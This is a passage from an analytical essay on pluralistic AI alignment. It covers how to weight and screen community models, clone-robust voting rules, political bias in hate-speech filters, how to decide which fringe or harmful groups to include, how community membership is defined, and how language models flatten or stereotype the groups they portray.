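Only the 65% can be reported as what "people in this country think", and the team still has to specify whether "people" means adults, citizens or voters, because each may need different weights. The other two schemes suit a system that helps people deliberate. A citizen preparing for a local meeting may gain more from a full account of the 10%'s views than from an accurate count of how many people hold each view. Wu and Bodhwani consider such choices defensible as long as the developers state whether they are estimating public opinion or deliberately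 changing the balance.

Equal weights are the hardest default to defend because they depend entirely on the group boundaries. They make sense only after the team has justified treating each group as one perspective. A minimum weight has a similar weakness, because a group that splits in two can claim it twice, so the rule has to cover splits.

### Clones in elections and in AI training

Voting theorists have studied the effect of near-duplicate candidates for decades. Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) begins with his election as class treasurer at age 12. His rival was Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

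Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set, and never changes which outsider wins if one does. Ordinary plurality voting doesn't meet this criterion because clones split their support. The alternative vote, also called instant-runoff voting, meets it by eliminating the candidate with the fewest votes and transferring those votes to each voter's next choice. Under this rule, if Charlotte's supporters had all ranked Michelle second, Michelle would have beaten Tideman by 23 votes to 13.

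Borda count, the rule that standard preference learning follows, has the opposite flaw of rewarding clones. Of the same 100 judges of draft answers A, B and C, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. No judge puts A between B and C, so B and C are clones. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45. With C included, B wins because every judge prefers B to C and so gives B an extra point. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) singles out this weakness of Borda count as a concern for AI training.

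Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extended the idea to answers that are nearly identical. They proved that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the scores that standard training produces. Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. In their example, three points on a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth point close to the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two lose little.

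They tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training scored romance highest, but after they added near-copies to the data, it scored art highest. The weighted method's scores hardly changed. They acknowledge that one simulated case does not show how often clones cause trouble in practice.

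*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies the principle to a system closer to a pool, in which a "jury" of small models, each fitted to one person's preferences, votes on a language model's draft answers. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting because the drafts tend to come in clusters of similar texts, which would otherwise split the vote. With simulated jurors from three centuries, the most frequent winner on a question about gender equality differed between instant-runoff and Borda count, and also changed with the jurors' century.

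That second result points to a limit of all this work for someone designing a pool. The methods of Tideman, Procaccia and colleagues, and Freedman protect against duplicate *options*, but a pool's clones are duplicate *voters*. If ten nearly identical models sit on Freedman's jury, instant-runoff voting gives them ten votes, and independence of clones doesn't prevent this.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, offer a method that a team could adapt. They designed it for news feeds, where a campaign can post thousands of versions of one claim. The method needs a measure of distance between items, and for a pool this could be the Jensen-Shannon distance between models' answers. In its simplest form, it works like this:

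1. Choose a radius and link every pair of items that are no further apart than that.
2. Put items in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items.
3. Give every class an equal weight, and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat for every radius up to a chosen maximum, and average the weights.

Suppose four groups have 80%, 76%, 50% and 20% support, the distance between two groups is the gap in percentage points, and the maximum radius is 20. Below a radius of 4, all four groups are separate and weigh 25% each. From 4 to 20, the first two form one class and weigh a sixth each, while the other two weigh a third each. Averaged over all radii, the weights are about 18%, 18%, 32% and 32%. Pooled support is then 50.8%, compared with 56.5% under equal weights.

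Someone still has to choose the distance measure, and Berriaud and colleagues insist that this choice should be open and agreed, because it determines which communities count as duplicates. Two communities may give the same answers for different reasons. Pacifists and libertarians might both oppose conscription, and a pool that treated them as duplicates because of that would wrongly halve their influence on everything else. The distance measure should therefore cover many subjects, and ideally the reasons people give as well.

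Sharing weight among clones is also wrong for estimating public opinion. If two large regions agree, each should keep its full population share, because their agreement is part of the opinion being estimated. The method suits equal weighting, which aims to give each distinct perspective the same prominence.

### Errors that an average hides

Even with the right weights, a pool can match the whole population while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model reverses these figures, so anyone asking for one group's view would get the other's. The average is still 50%, so a test on the whole population would show no error, even though the model is off by 60 points for each group.

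The models that Chen and colleagues tested come uncomfortably close to this. When asked for a spread of answers instead of a single one, most matched the overall American results very closely but still tended to exaggerate how much identity determines opinion.

A single score can hide a missing answer as well as a misrepresented group. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, but the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The error seems small because only 10 percentage points are misplaced, even though the model omits a view held by one in ten people in the group.

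Teams should therefore report errors for each group as well as overall. An average over all respondents mostly reflects the largest groups, while an average over groups counts a tiny group as much as a huge one. Reporting the error for the worst group exposes a failure that both averages can hide, but it requires enough respondents in each group. With the 144 cells of 14 people, sampling error alone would usually make a flawless model appear at least 35 points wrong about some cell. The worst-group figure is worth publishing only for groups of at least a few hundred respondents. For smaller groups, the team can give a pooled estimate with its uncertainty, or say that it does not know how well the model represents them.

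## Deciding on fringe and harmful groups

A team may have enough text and survey respondents to model a group well but still hesitate to include it because the group is tiny, holds false beliefs, or wants to harm other people. The word "fringe" doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a team that relies on it can easily exclude a harmless group for being small or include a dangerous one for being popular.

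### Small, mistaken and dangerous groups

Jehovah's Witnesses are a small minority in almost every country. They refuse blood transfusions because of how they read the Bible, but they don't try to stop others from having them. But false beliefs are often widespread. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that the typical respondent in a high-income country underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated, and that substantial minorities in wealthy democracies reject evolution, vaccine safety or human-caused climate change.

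Harmful views can be common. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. They also count well over two billion adults in countries where most people reject homosexuality. That total appears to include people who disagree with the majority, so it overstates how many hold the view. Even so, no cut-off for small groups would remove views this common.

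A group can also hold several kinds of view. Someone who refuses vaccines may believe that vaccines cause autism, which research has refuted, and also that no government should force medical treatment on anyone, which research can't settle. A team that judges "vaccine refusers" as a block must accept or reject both views together. It is better to judge each claim and aim separately before deciding about the group.

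### What each mode requires

Suppose a survey asks about immigration, and 46% of adults want more of it, 46% want less, and 8% want to expel everyone born abroad. If the team leaves the last group out of its population estimate, the other two rise to 50% each, and a reader will conclude that nobody wants expulsions. This estimate is wrong, because a team that has named all adults in the country as its reference population has already included the 8%. Immigrants have a particularly strong interest in knowing how large that group is.

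However, reporting a distribution is different from sampling from it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes distributional pluralism as producing an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of the population holds it. Taken literally, this would mean that the system answered 8% of users who asked about immigration with a call for expulsions. A system that tells every user "8% want expulsions" gives the same information without arguing for expulsions. The team can take that number from the survey without using a community model.

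For Overton pluralism, leaving some views out is part of the aim. Sorensen and colleagues define the Overton window W(x) of a question x as the set of all reasonable answers to it. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if

M(x) = W(x)

Because the two sets must be equal, an answer fails if it includes an unreasonable view or omits a reasonable one. Deciding what belongs in W is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues suggest writing the list by hand or surveying people and clustering similar responses into candidate answers, but a survey can't show which candidates are reasonable.

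*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it is unclear for whom an answer must be reasonable, and proposes tying each view to a social role instead of listing anonymous alternatives. Attribution helps readers judge a view, but someone still has to decide which views to list. On questions of fact, the team should also let strong evidence override popularity, because under Sorensen and colleagues' definition a falsehood can count as reasonable on the basis of wide agreement alone.

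In the steerable mode, the main distinction is between describing a group and speaking as it. A teacher, a content moderator or the sister of a new recruit may need to know what a violent movement believes and why people join, but none of them needs a recruitment speech in the movement's voice. The team could keep a community model for the movement, let the main model read the community model's comments, and show users only third-person descriptions.

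Refusing to answer is less neutral than it looks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which proposes a way to train on conflicting preferences, accepts that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's views. But it warns that overusing refusals makes a system less useful, and that seemingly neutral answers may contain hidden framing.

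### What builders did about hateful groups

*Modular Pluralism* warns in its ethics statement that hateful groups may seek representation and that someone could train a community model on hateful posts. It leaves screening to whoever applies the system, who should make sure that no community model is "specially engineered for malicious purposes". Because this condition concerns the builder's intentions, a racist group that trained a faithful model of its own writing only to be represented could claim to meet it.

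The same statement calls for broader representation, because a badly designed pool may reinforce stereotypes. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict whenever an unpopular group applies, and the statement doesn't explain how to choose between them.

A 2022 case shows that a model can represent a community faithfully and still be unacceptable. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, trained GPT-4chan on posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board and released a video about it (The Gradient, 2022). He had also let it post on the board without identifying it as a bot. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, thought it could have "pushed somebody over the edge in their worldview" (Fortune, 2022).

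Hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, though they allowed that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed unrestricted deployment, but he called a letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The signatories and Tran thus agreed that training a model on a group's writing and releasing it to the public need separate decisions, and this distinction matters for a pool.

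### A hate-speech filter can take a side

*Modular Pluralism*'s default pool avoided the worst of this problem because Feng and colleagues had already filtered its texts with a hate-speech classifier. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned on a standard collection of labelled tweets.

The paper also gives evidence that such classifiers can lean politically. The researchers further trained copies of RoBERTa on four of the cleaned collections, then used the same examples to teach every copy to detect hate speech. The table gives their scores for detecting hate aimed at five groups of people, where higher is better.

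| Text used for further training | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, left | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Reddit, left | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| News, right | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Reddit, right | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The detectors built on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those built on right-leaning text were better at recognising hate against white people. Feng and colleagues write that the right-leaning detectors also tended to do better on hate against men, but only the one trained on news did. The one trained on Reddit scored lowest of the four. Most of the gaps are only one or two points, and overall accuracy was almost identical, at 88.3% to 88.8%, so a team that checked only overall accuracy would miss these differences.

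These results show that a filter can be partisan, but they don't show which way the original filter leaned. It had no extra partisan training and was not tested this way. More worryingly, the text that caused these differences had already passed through the filter, so polite but slanted writing was enough to change which groups a detector protected.

One remedy, tested in the same experiments, is to combine the partisan detectors. Feng and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 88.8% for the best single detector to 90.2%, and from 90.2% to 91.8% on a second test. They add that people may need to resolve the detectors' disagreements. A team screening a community's texts could likewise use both left-leaning and right-leaning filters and have human reviewers read the passages on which the filters disagree.

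Even an unbiased filter can misrepresent a community, because it removes passages but keeps the community's label. If a quarter of a forum's posts attack immigrants and the filter deletes them, the resulting model will be less hostile to immigrants than the forum is. That may be acceptable for an Overton answer, but it misleads anyone who asks what the forum is like. The team should publish how much text it removed from each community's data.

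### Five rules tried on four groups

A filter catches hateful language but can't decide which communities belong in the pool. For that, a team needs a rule, and five candidates come up repeatedly:

- Public acceptance: include views that the general public currently finds acceptable. This is the Overton window in its original political sense.
- Reasonableness: include people who are willing to live with others on fair terms and who accept that thoughtful people can disagree. This is the idea that the philosopher John Rawls developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993).
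- Due weight: include views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, as Wikipedia does.
- Legality: include any group that the law permits.
- Harm: exclude a view only if including it would harm others.

The table applies them to a small religious group, vaccine refusers, a banned party and a movement that most people once thought extreme. The party is the African National Congress (ANC), which South Africa's apartheid government banned from 1960 to 1990. The movement is the campaign to legalise interracial marriage in the United States, as it stood in 1958.

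| Group | Public acceptance | Reasonableness | Due weight | Legality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Depends on how tolerant the country is | Include | Include briefly | Include in most countries, exclude in Russia | Include for adults, disputed for children |
| Vaccine refusers | Include where they are numerous | Include the objection to compulsion | Include the objection, not the disproved claims | Include | Disputed, since refusal can expose others to disease |
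| ANC before 1990 | Depends on whether "the public" includes Black South Africans | Include its demand for equal citizenship | Depends on whose press counts as reliable | Exclude | Disputed, since it had an armed wing |
| Interracial marriage campaign, 1958 | Exclude | Include | Include as a minority view | Include the argument, although many states banned the marriages | Include |

Public acceptance is the worst criterion for deciding which views to include, though current opinion is still worth reporting. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did by 2021. A system limited to acceptable opinions in 1958 would have hidden the campaign for interracial marriage from the people it needed to persuade, and users would have taken its absence as further proof that nobody sensible agreed with it.

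Excluding groups that are banned by law is an easy rule to apply, but it treats very different groups alike. West Germany banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952 as a successor to the Nazis, South Africa banned the ANC for opposing white rule, and Russia banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremists in 2017. The rule would exclude all three, and that result depends on who was in government. A company still has to obey the law where it operates. If that is why it excludes a group, it should say so rather than call the group harmful.

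Due weight works well for facts. It lets a health service explain that some people think vaccines cause autism without presenting this as one of two equal sides. It is much less useful for values, since medical journals have no special authority on whether the state may compel treatment. It also reproduces publishers' judgment, so a community that newspapers ignore gets little weight however many people belong to it.

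The rule is controversial even on Wikipedia. In *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*, the site's co-founder Larry Sanger contrasts the current policy with his 2002 draft, which said that articles should "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The current policy calls for proportionate treatment of significant views published by reliable sources. Sanger's draft wouldn't work for a pool, which can't contain every side of every dispute. But he is right that the decision now depends mostly on what counts as "significant" and "reliable", and a team that borrows the rule would have to publish its list of reliable sources.

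Rawls's test of reasonableness separates the ANC's demand for equal citizenship from the programme of the Socialist Reich Party, which neither legality nor popularity can do. It also gives a small sect the same standing as a large church. But the test takes equal citizenship as given. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys from several Muslim-majority countries in which most people supported sharia penalties, including death for leaving Islam. The test would exclude that view from an Overton answer even where the majority holds it, and many people there would call the exclusion foreign interference. A team that uses the test should admit that it is a moral commitment, and report the majority's opinion accurately in its population estimates.

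The harm rule is useful because it takes context into account. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Similarly, a pool could describe a movement's grievances to a student but decline to write the movement's leaflets. The rule's weakness is that people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for their child.

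Handling all four groups requires a combination of rules. The system should present a factual claim as true only if the evidence supports it. Reasonableness is the best available test for which values belong in an Overton answer, and harm should determine what the system may say on a group's behalf. Public acceptance and legality are facts to record alongside the decision.

### The argument over a wide pool

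One argument for including almost everyone is that the people drawing the boundary will probably make mistakes. Ziems and colleagues warn that pluralistic methods still define which perspectives are "in bounds", and so may silence marginalised views outside the mainstream. Feng and colleagues also warn that filtering data risks "censorship and exclusion from political participation". A wrongly excluded group may never get to show that the decision was a mistake, because users don't see what the group would have said.

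The usual reply to the free-speech case for including harmful groups is that inclusion can also silence people. If a pool includes a group that wants to drive out a minority, members of that minority may stop using the service. A model can also repeat the group's case to millions of users, more fluently than most of the group's members could. Mill argued for letting people speak, and a developer who declines to build a model that speaks for a group does not stop its members from speaking. These are strong reasons not to give a hateful group a voice, but they don't justify leaving the group out of a count.

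Kazeev and Phan argue for exclusion. They object to aligning AI with whatever people currently prefer, because popular preferences can keep a society in a bad state. In one international survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe in the course of one's duties is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan think tolerating bribery is a rational response to corrupt institutions, which is why it worries them. An assistant adapted to local attitudes would help its users arrange bribes and favours, making it harder for anyone to escape the system.

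One proposal is to set fixed minimum standards that apply however pluralistic an AI system is. The system should aim to give help that works, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Within those standards, it can adapt to different languages and customs, and present both sides of real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. Developers should publish the standards with their reasons and let affected communities challenge them. This openness is the best part of the proposal, because most developers already have limits of this kind, and users would be better able to object to them if they were written down.

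Kazeev and Phan defend the floor against the possible objection that it is itself a product of one culture. They argue that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They say substantive values, such as gender roles, have no such outside standard.

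That reply makes the floor less culturally specific, but too weak for Kazeev and Phan's own examples. They want to keep AI from endorsing caste segregation and from reproducing misogyny. Yet someone can argue that women should obey their husbands without getting a fact wrong, lying or breaking a law. If there is no outside standard for gender roles, then under Kazeev and Phan's test this view is a legitimate trade-off wherever the law allows it. Excluding it requires a further principle about equal standing or harm to others, and the critics say a culture has to supply that principle.

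A team can accept most of the arguments for both wide inclusion and exclusion if it treats different uses of the pool separately. Wide inclusion is right when the pool is used to count or describe people, because leaving a group out deprives users of information. The case for exclusion is strongest when the system would give advice or produce persuasive text for a group.

### Who finds an answer toxic

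A rule based on harm depends on who judges what is harmful. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each of them five answers that a language model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Participants rated each answer on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

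People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. These two percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings and presumably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, not to the scores themselves. Political views, ethnicity and age made no significant difference to toxicity ratings but did affect other ratings. Conservatives found the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with white ones.

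The absence of a political difference offers some hope that the left and right can agree on a toxicity standard. But the prompts covered only gender, and conservatives were underrepresented, so a real difference on other subjects could easily have gone unnoticed. Women did not share a single standard, and neither did men. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on toxicity was only 0.38 within each group.

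The researchers then trained seven small models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly but consistently less toxic text than those trained on men's. The difference was 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, if the reported scores run from 0 to 1. A team that recruits mostly men to screen communities should therefore expect a somewhat more permissive filter, even if no one intended it.

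How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a much larger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

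Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Part of the advantage could come from more training data, since each answer had about three raters. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from letting a minority's strong objection count. Requiring full agreement did worst, and it must have discarded most of the answers.

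Another language model scored the toxicity of the trained models' text and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The study also judged individual answers, which show only part of what a community is like. Its lesson still applies when reviewers disagree about whether a community's text is harmful. The team should keep all their ratings and look at who objected and how strongly, because a simple majority vote could admit text that nearly every member of the targeted group finds threatening.

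### A procedure with more than two outcomes

Most of these disputes are harder than they need to be because teams treat inclusion as a yes-or-no decision. There are at least three options in between:

| Option | What users get | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | The group's comments can inform answers in every mode | The group is small or unpopular, but its views pass the tests |
| Inclusion with a flag | The group's view, with a note on any conflict with the evidence | A legitimate value rests partly on a false claim |
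| Description only | An account of the group in the third person | The group's aims would harm others, but people need to understand it |
| Count only | The group's share of opinion, without its arguments | The arguments add nothing that users need, or spreading them is dangerous |
| Exclusion | Nothing from the group, and a notice that the answer is incomplete | The law requires it, or even a count would put people at risk |

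The second option resembles the recommendation in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that models in conversation mark any view they express as partial and point out when a user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views. Flags have to follow the same standard for everyone. If the system corrects vaccine refusers but does not correct a popular party's false statistics, being flagged becomes a sign of a group's low status.

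Exclusion can protect the group itself. In a country that persecutes a sect, publishing how many members live in each region could help the police find them. The team should withhold those figures and say the estimate is incomplete, instead of quietly dividing the sect's share among everyone else.

To choose among the options, a team can work through these steps:

1. Write down the exact claim or aim that causes concern. "Extremist" is not specific enough, but "calls for the expulsion of people born abroad" is.
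2. Separate facts, values and plans. Check the facts against evidence, ask whether the values leave others their equal standing, and ask whom the plans would hurt.
3. Decide for each mode separately. For each one, identify what harm would come from the system's own output, as distinct from the harm the group already does.
4. Choose the least restrictive option that prevents that harm. If describing the group is safe, the team has no reason to stop at counting it.
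5. Test the screening. Run filters with different political leanings, include people whom the group targets among the reviewers, and keep their individual ratings.
6. Record the decision and set a date to review it.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) offers a good template for recording boundary decisions. The record should identify the excluded claim, give the reason in terms of rights or safety, name the authority that decided, preserve dissenting opinions when that is safe, and provide a way to appeal or revise the decision. Mushkani accepts that some positions fall outside the boundary, including those that deny others equal standing or enable targeted harm. Mushkani also says that nobody has yet shown that the paper's wider framework improves decisions. But a record takes little effort to keep, and without one a later team can't tell whether its predecessors excluded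 a group because it was dangerous, because it was wrong, or because nobody had collected its texts.

A health service that applied these steps to vaccine refusers would reach a different result for each mode. Its estimate of public opinion would count them in full. An Overton answer about compulsory vaccination would include their objection to state compulsion as a reasonable view. It would leave out the claim that vaccines cause autism, or mention it only as refuted by research. If a user asked how refusers think, the service would describe their reasons and correct the false ones where they appear. It would decline to write a leaflet in their name telling parents that the measles vaccine causes autism. It would record that claim as the reason for declining, so that a refuser who objects only to compulsion could see that the decision was not about them.

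## Letting members define, check or refuse their own model

A team can apply all these screening rules to vaccine refusers without ever speaking to one. Teams often fail to consult groups that nobody wants to exclude, too. If a system presents a model as the voice of a community, that community's members have a strong case for helping to decide who belongs to the community, whether the model resembles them, and whether the model should exist.

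### What entitles a model to speak for a community

Accuracy alone does not give a model the right to represent a community, just as a pollster who correctly predicts how a village will vote has no right to vote on its behalf. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers nevertheless usually judge AI representatives by how closely they match the preferences people express, for example in surveys.

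In *The Representative Claim*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2006) argued that representation is a claim that someone makes and others can accept or reject, and that elections are only one setting for it. In his scheme, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent.

For the right-leaning Reddit model, the maker is the development team, the subject is the model, and the audience is whoever uses the system. The referent is the people who post in right-leaning Reddit forums. The object is the picture of those people that the model's comments create, which can differ from what they are actually like.

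Saward holds that any such claim is open to challenge, because the people it describes can always ask what right its maker has to tell them what they want. This is hard when a team builds a model from scraped posts, because the posters don't know the model exists and users see a blended answer that may not mention the community at all. Saward gives a similar example, in which someone tells Western politicians, rather than the societies concerned, that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of debt-ridden societies. He warns that claims like this can silence people by taking over their voice.

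In *Making Representations*, Saward argues that a claim to represent people gains democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Theorists can examine those conditions but can't accept the claim on the constituency's behalf. By this standard, a model trained on scraped posts does not yet represent anyone, however accurate it is, because the people it describes haven't heard of it and so can't have accepted it. The team can still use the model under a more modest label, such as "trained on posts from these 40 forums".

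Some critics object that this view gives observers no way to reject absurd claims. The worry is reasonable for models too, since a party's supporters might approve a model that leaves out their uglier opinions. A team therefore needs both the members' acceptance and a separate test of the model's accuracy.

The distinction matters most when a government consults the model. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) proposed polling AI agents about new data centers, because public hearings often come late and attract few people. But agents built on Qwen, a Chinese model, stressed economic factors and expressed trust in government more than those built on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, so a council could change its residents' simulated opinion by switching to another supplier's model. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government can't meet a duty to consult a community by asking a model what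 that community would say, and calls the practice "technocratic ventriloquism".

### Four ways to decide who is a member

Before members can accept or reject a model, someone has to decide who counts as a member. A team can rely on what people call themselves, an official category, observed behaviour, or recognition by other members.

A team working from scraped text usually has to assign people to communities by their behaviour. *RedditPersona* (2026), a method for adapting models to online communities, kept 301,429 users who had each commented in at least two subreddits. Its baseline rule then assigned each user to the subreddit where they were most active. Under this rule, a Catholic who posts in a football subreddit every day and in a Catholic one once a week would be assigned to the football community.

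The four rules can produce very different communities, as they do for the Cherokee people of the United States:

| Rule | Whom it counts as Cherokee | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | About 819,000 people in the 2010 census | Anyone can claim membership |
| Official category | Citizens of three federally recognised tribes, well under half that number | It repeats the decisions of past officials |
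| Observed behaviour | People who post in Cherokee-language forums, for example | It includes outsiders learning the language and omits members who never post |
| Recognition by other members | Whoever existing citizens vote to accept | A majority can expel a minority |

An official membership list can leave out people who consider themselves members. Some Cherokees enslaved Black people before the American Civil War, and an 1866 treaty gave those people and their descendants, known as the Freedmen, the rights of Cherokee citizens. In 2007, about 77% of voters in a Cherokee Nation referendum supported an amendment that removed some 2,800 Freedmen descendants from citizenship. A federal court upheld their treaty rights in 2017. A team that followed the official list would have included or excluded them depending on the year, though they had called themselves Cherokee citizens throughout.

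No single membership rule is best for every community. A people with its own government has a strong claim to set its own membership, while for most religions, political movements and identities, self-identification is the least presumptuous default. Where membership is disputed, the team should tag the disputed members' texts, train the model with and without them, and publish how the answers change. If the answers barely differ, the dispute matters more for the model's label than for its output, but if they differ a lot, using a single model would favor one side of the dispute.

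### The risk of hardening a category

The sociologist Rogers Brubaker would object to the whole exercise. In *Ethnicity without groups*, he criticised "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic groups, nations and races as sharply bounded, internally uniform actors with common purposes. He distinguished a category, such as everyone recorded as Serb in a census, from a group whose members recognise one another, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is at best a potential basis for a group. Its "groupness" varies over time and may never be high.

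Brubaker also argued that talking about groups helps to create them. Political leaders who invoke "the Serbs" are often trying to create a united people that does not yet exist. A community model could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If millions of users ask what Muslims think about a subject and receive one confident answer, some will come to expect that answer from Muslims, and some Muslims may feel pressure to give it.

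The best reply is that a group nobody names also goes unserved. France, for example, collects almost no official statistics on ethnicity, which makes discrimination harder to measure. In AI, the poor fit between the default pool and Nigerian opinion was visible only because the researchers reported Nigeria separately. Saward similarly argues that people need an identity before a claim can silence them, but that identity also gives them a basis for dissent.

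Brubaker's argument allows that ethnicity is real, and he says its power doesn't depend on the existence of bounded groups. A team can follow him by measuring groupness on each subject, checking how far members agree with one another and differ from everyone else. If Catholics in a country are as divided as their neighbours over taxes, the system should not offer a "Catholic view" on taxes, even if it offers several Catholic views on abortion.

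### How models portray groups from outside

Members also need to check models because there is good evidence that models often portray a group as outsiders see it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 American identities. They asked people to answer as themselves or to imitate someone from another group, and told the models to answer as a member of each group. They then measured which set of human answers the models' text more closely resembled.

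When asked what it is like to live in America with a given identity, the models playing a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The effect did not appear when the models were asked to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively.

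The likely cause is that online text rarely records who wrote it. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, an outsider may well have written it. A model trained only on members' own writing avoids this problem, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities. Their warning does apply to CultureBank's continents, whose "members" may be tourists.

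Wang and colleagues also found that a model's answers for a group vary less than the members' own answers, which they call flattening. When asked each question 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five available positions. Raising the setting that controls randomness did not fix this, because the text turned into nonsense before its meaning became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to a training method that rewards likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce rare opinions at their true rate.

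All four models date from 2023, but later work reports the same problem. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated copies of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 measures. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that choosing personas to match the real mix of personalities does not eliminate either misportrayal or flattening. The most relevant result for anyone training a model is in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which found that fine-tuning models to play personas made the simulated population narrower without making the individual personas more faithful.

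Flattening within groups can occur alongside the exaggerated gaps between groups that Chen and colleagues found in simulated survey answers. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed Americans inkblots and abstract art and asked what came to mind. They then had language models guess each person's group from the words alone. The table gives the share of correct guesses about party. Chance is 50%, and the range covers the two models that guessed.

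| Source of the words | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats answering for themselves | 46–49% |
| People predicting what each party would see | 57–65% |
| GPT-4o mini told "You are a Republican" or "You are a Democrat" | 51–54% |
| GPT-4o mini predicting what each party would see | 84–90% |

So the two parties saw much the same things, people exaggerated the difference somewhat, and the model exaggerated it far more. The researchers had falsely told the human predictors that such differences exist, which probably increased their exaggeration. Inkblots are also an extreme case, because they give the parties little to disagree about, unlike a political question such as taxes. The abstract says the problem persisted after fine-tuning, but this "fine-tuning" only put a participant's earlier answers in the prompt, so the result is not evidence about training. The study does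 suggest that asking a model to describe a community can produce a sharper stereotype than asking it to answer as a member. A system that answers only in the third person, as the previous section advised for dangerous groups, needs its descriptions checked too.

### Checks that members can carry out

The simplest check is an unlabelled comparison. The team mixes members' answers to a set of questions with the model's answers, then asks other members which ones came from members.

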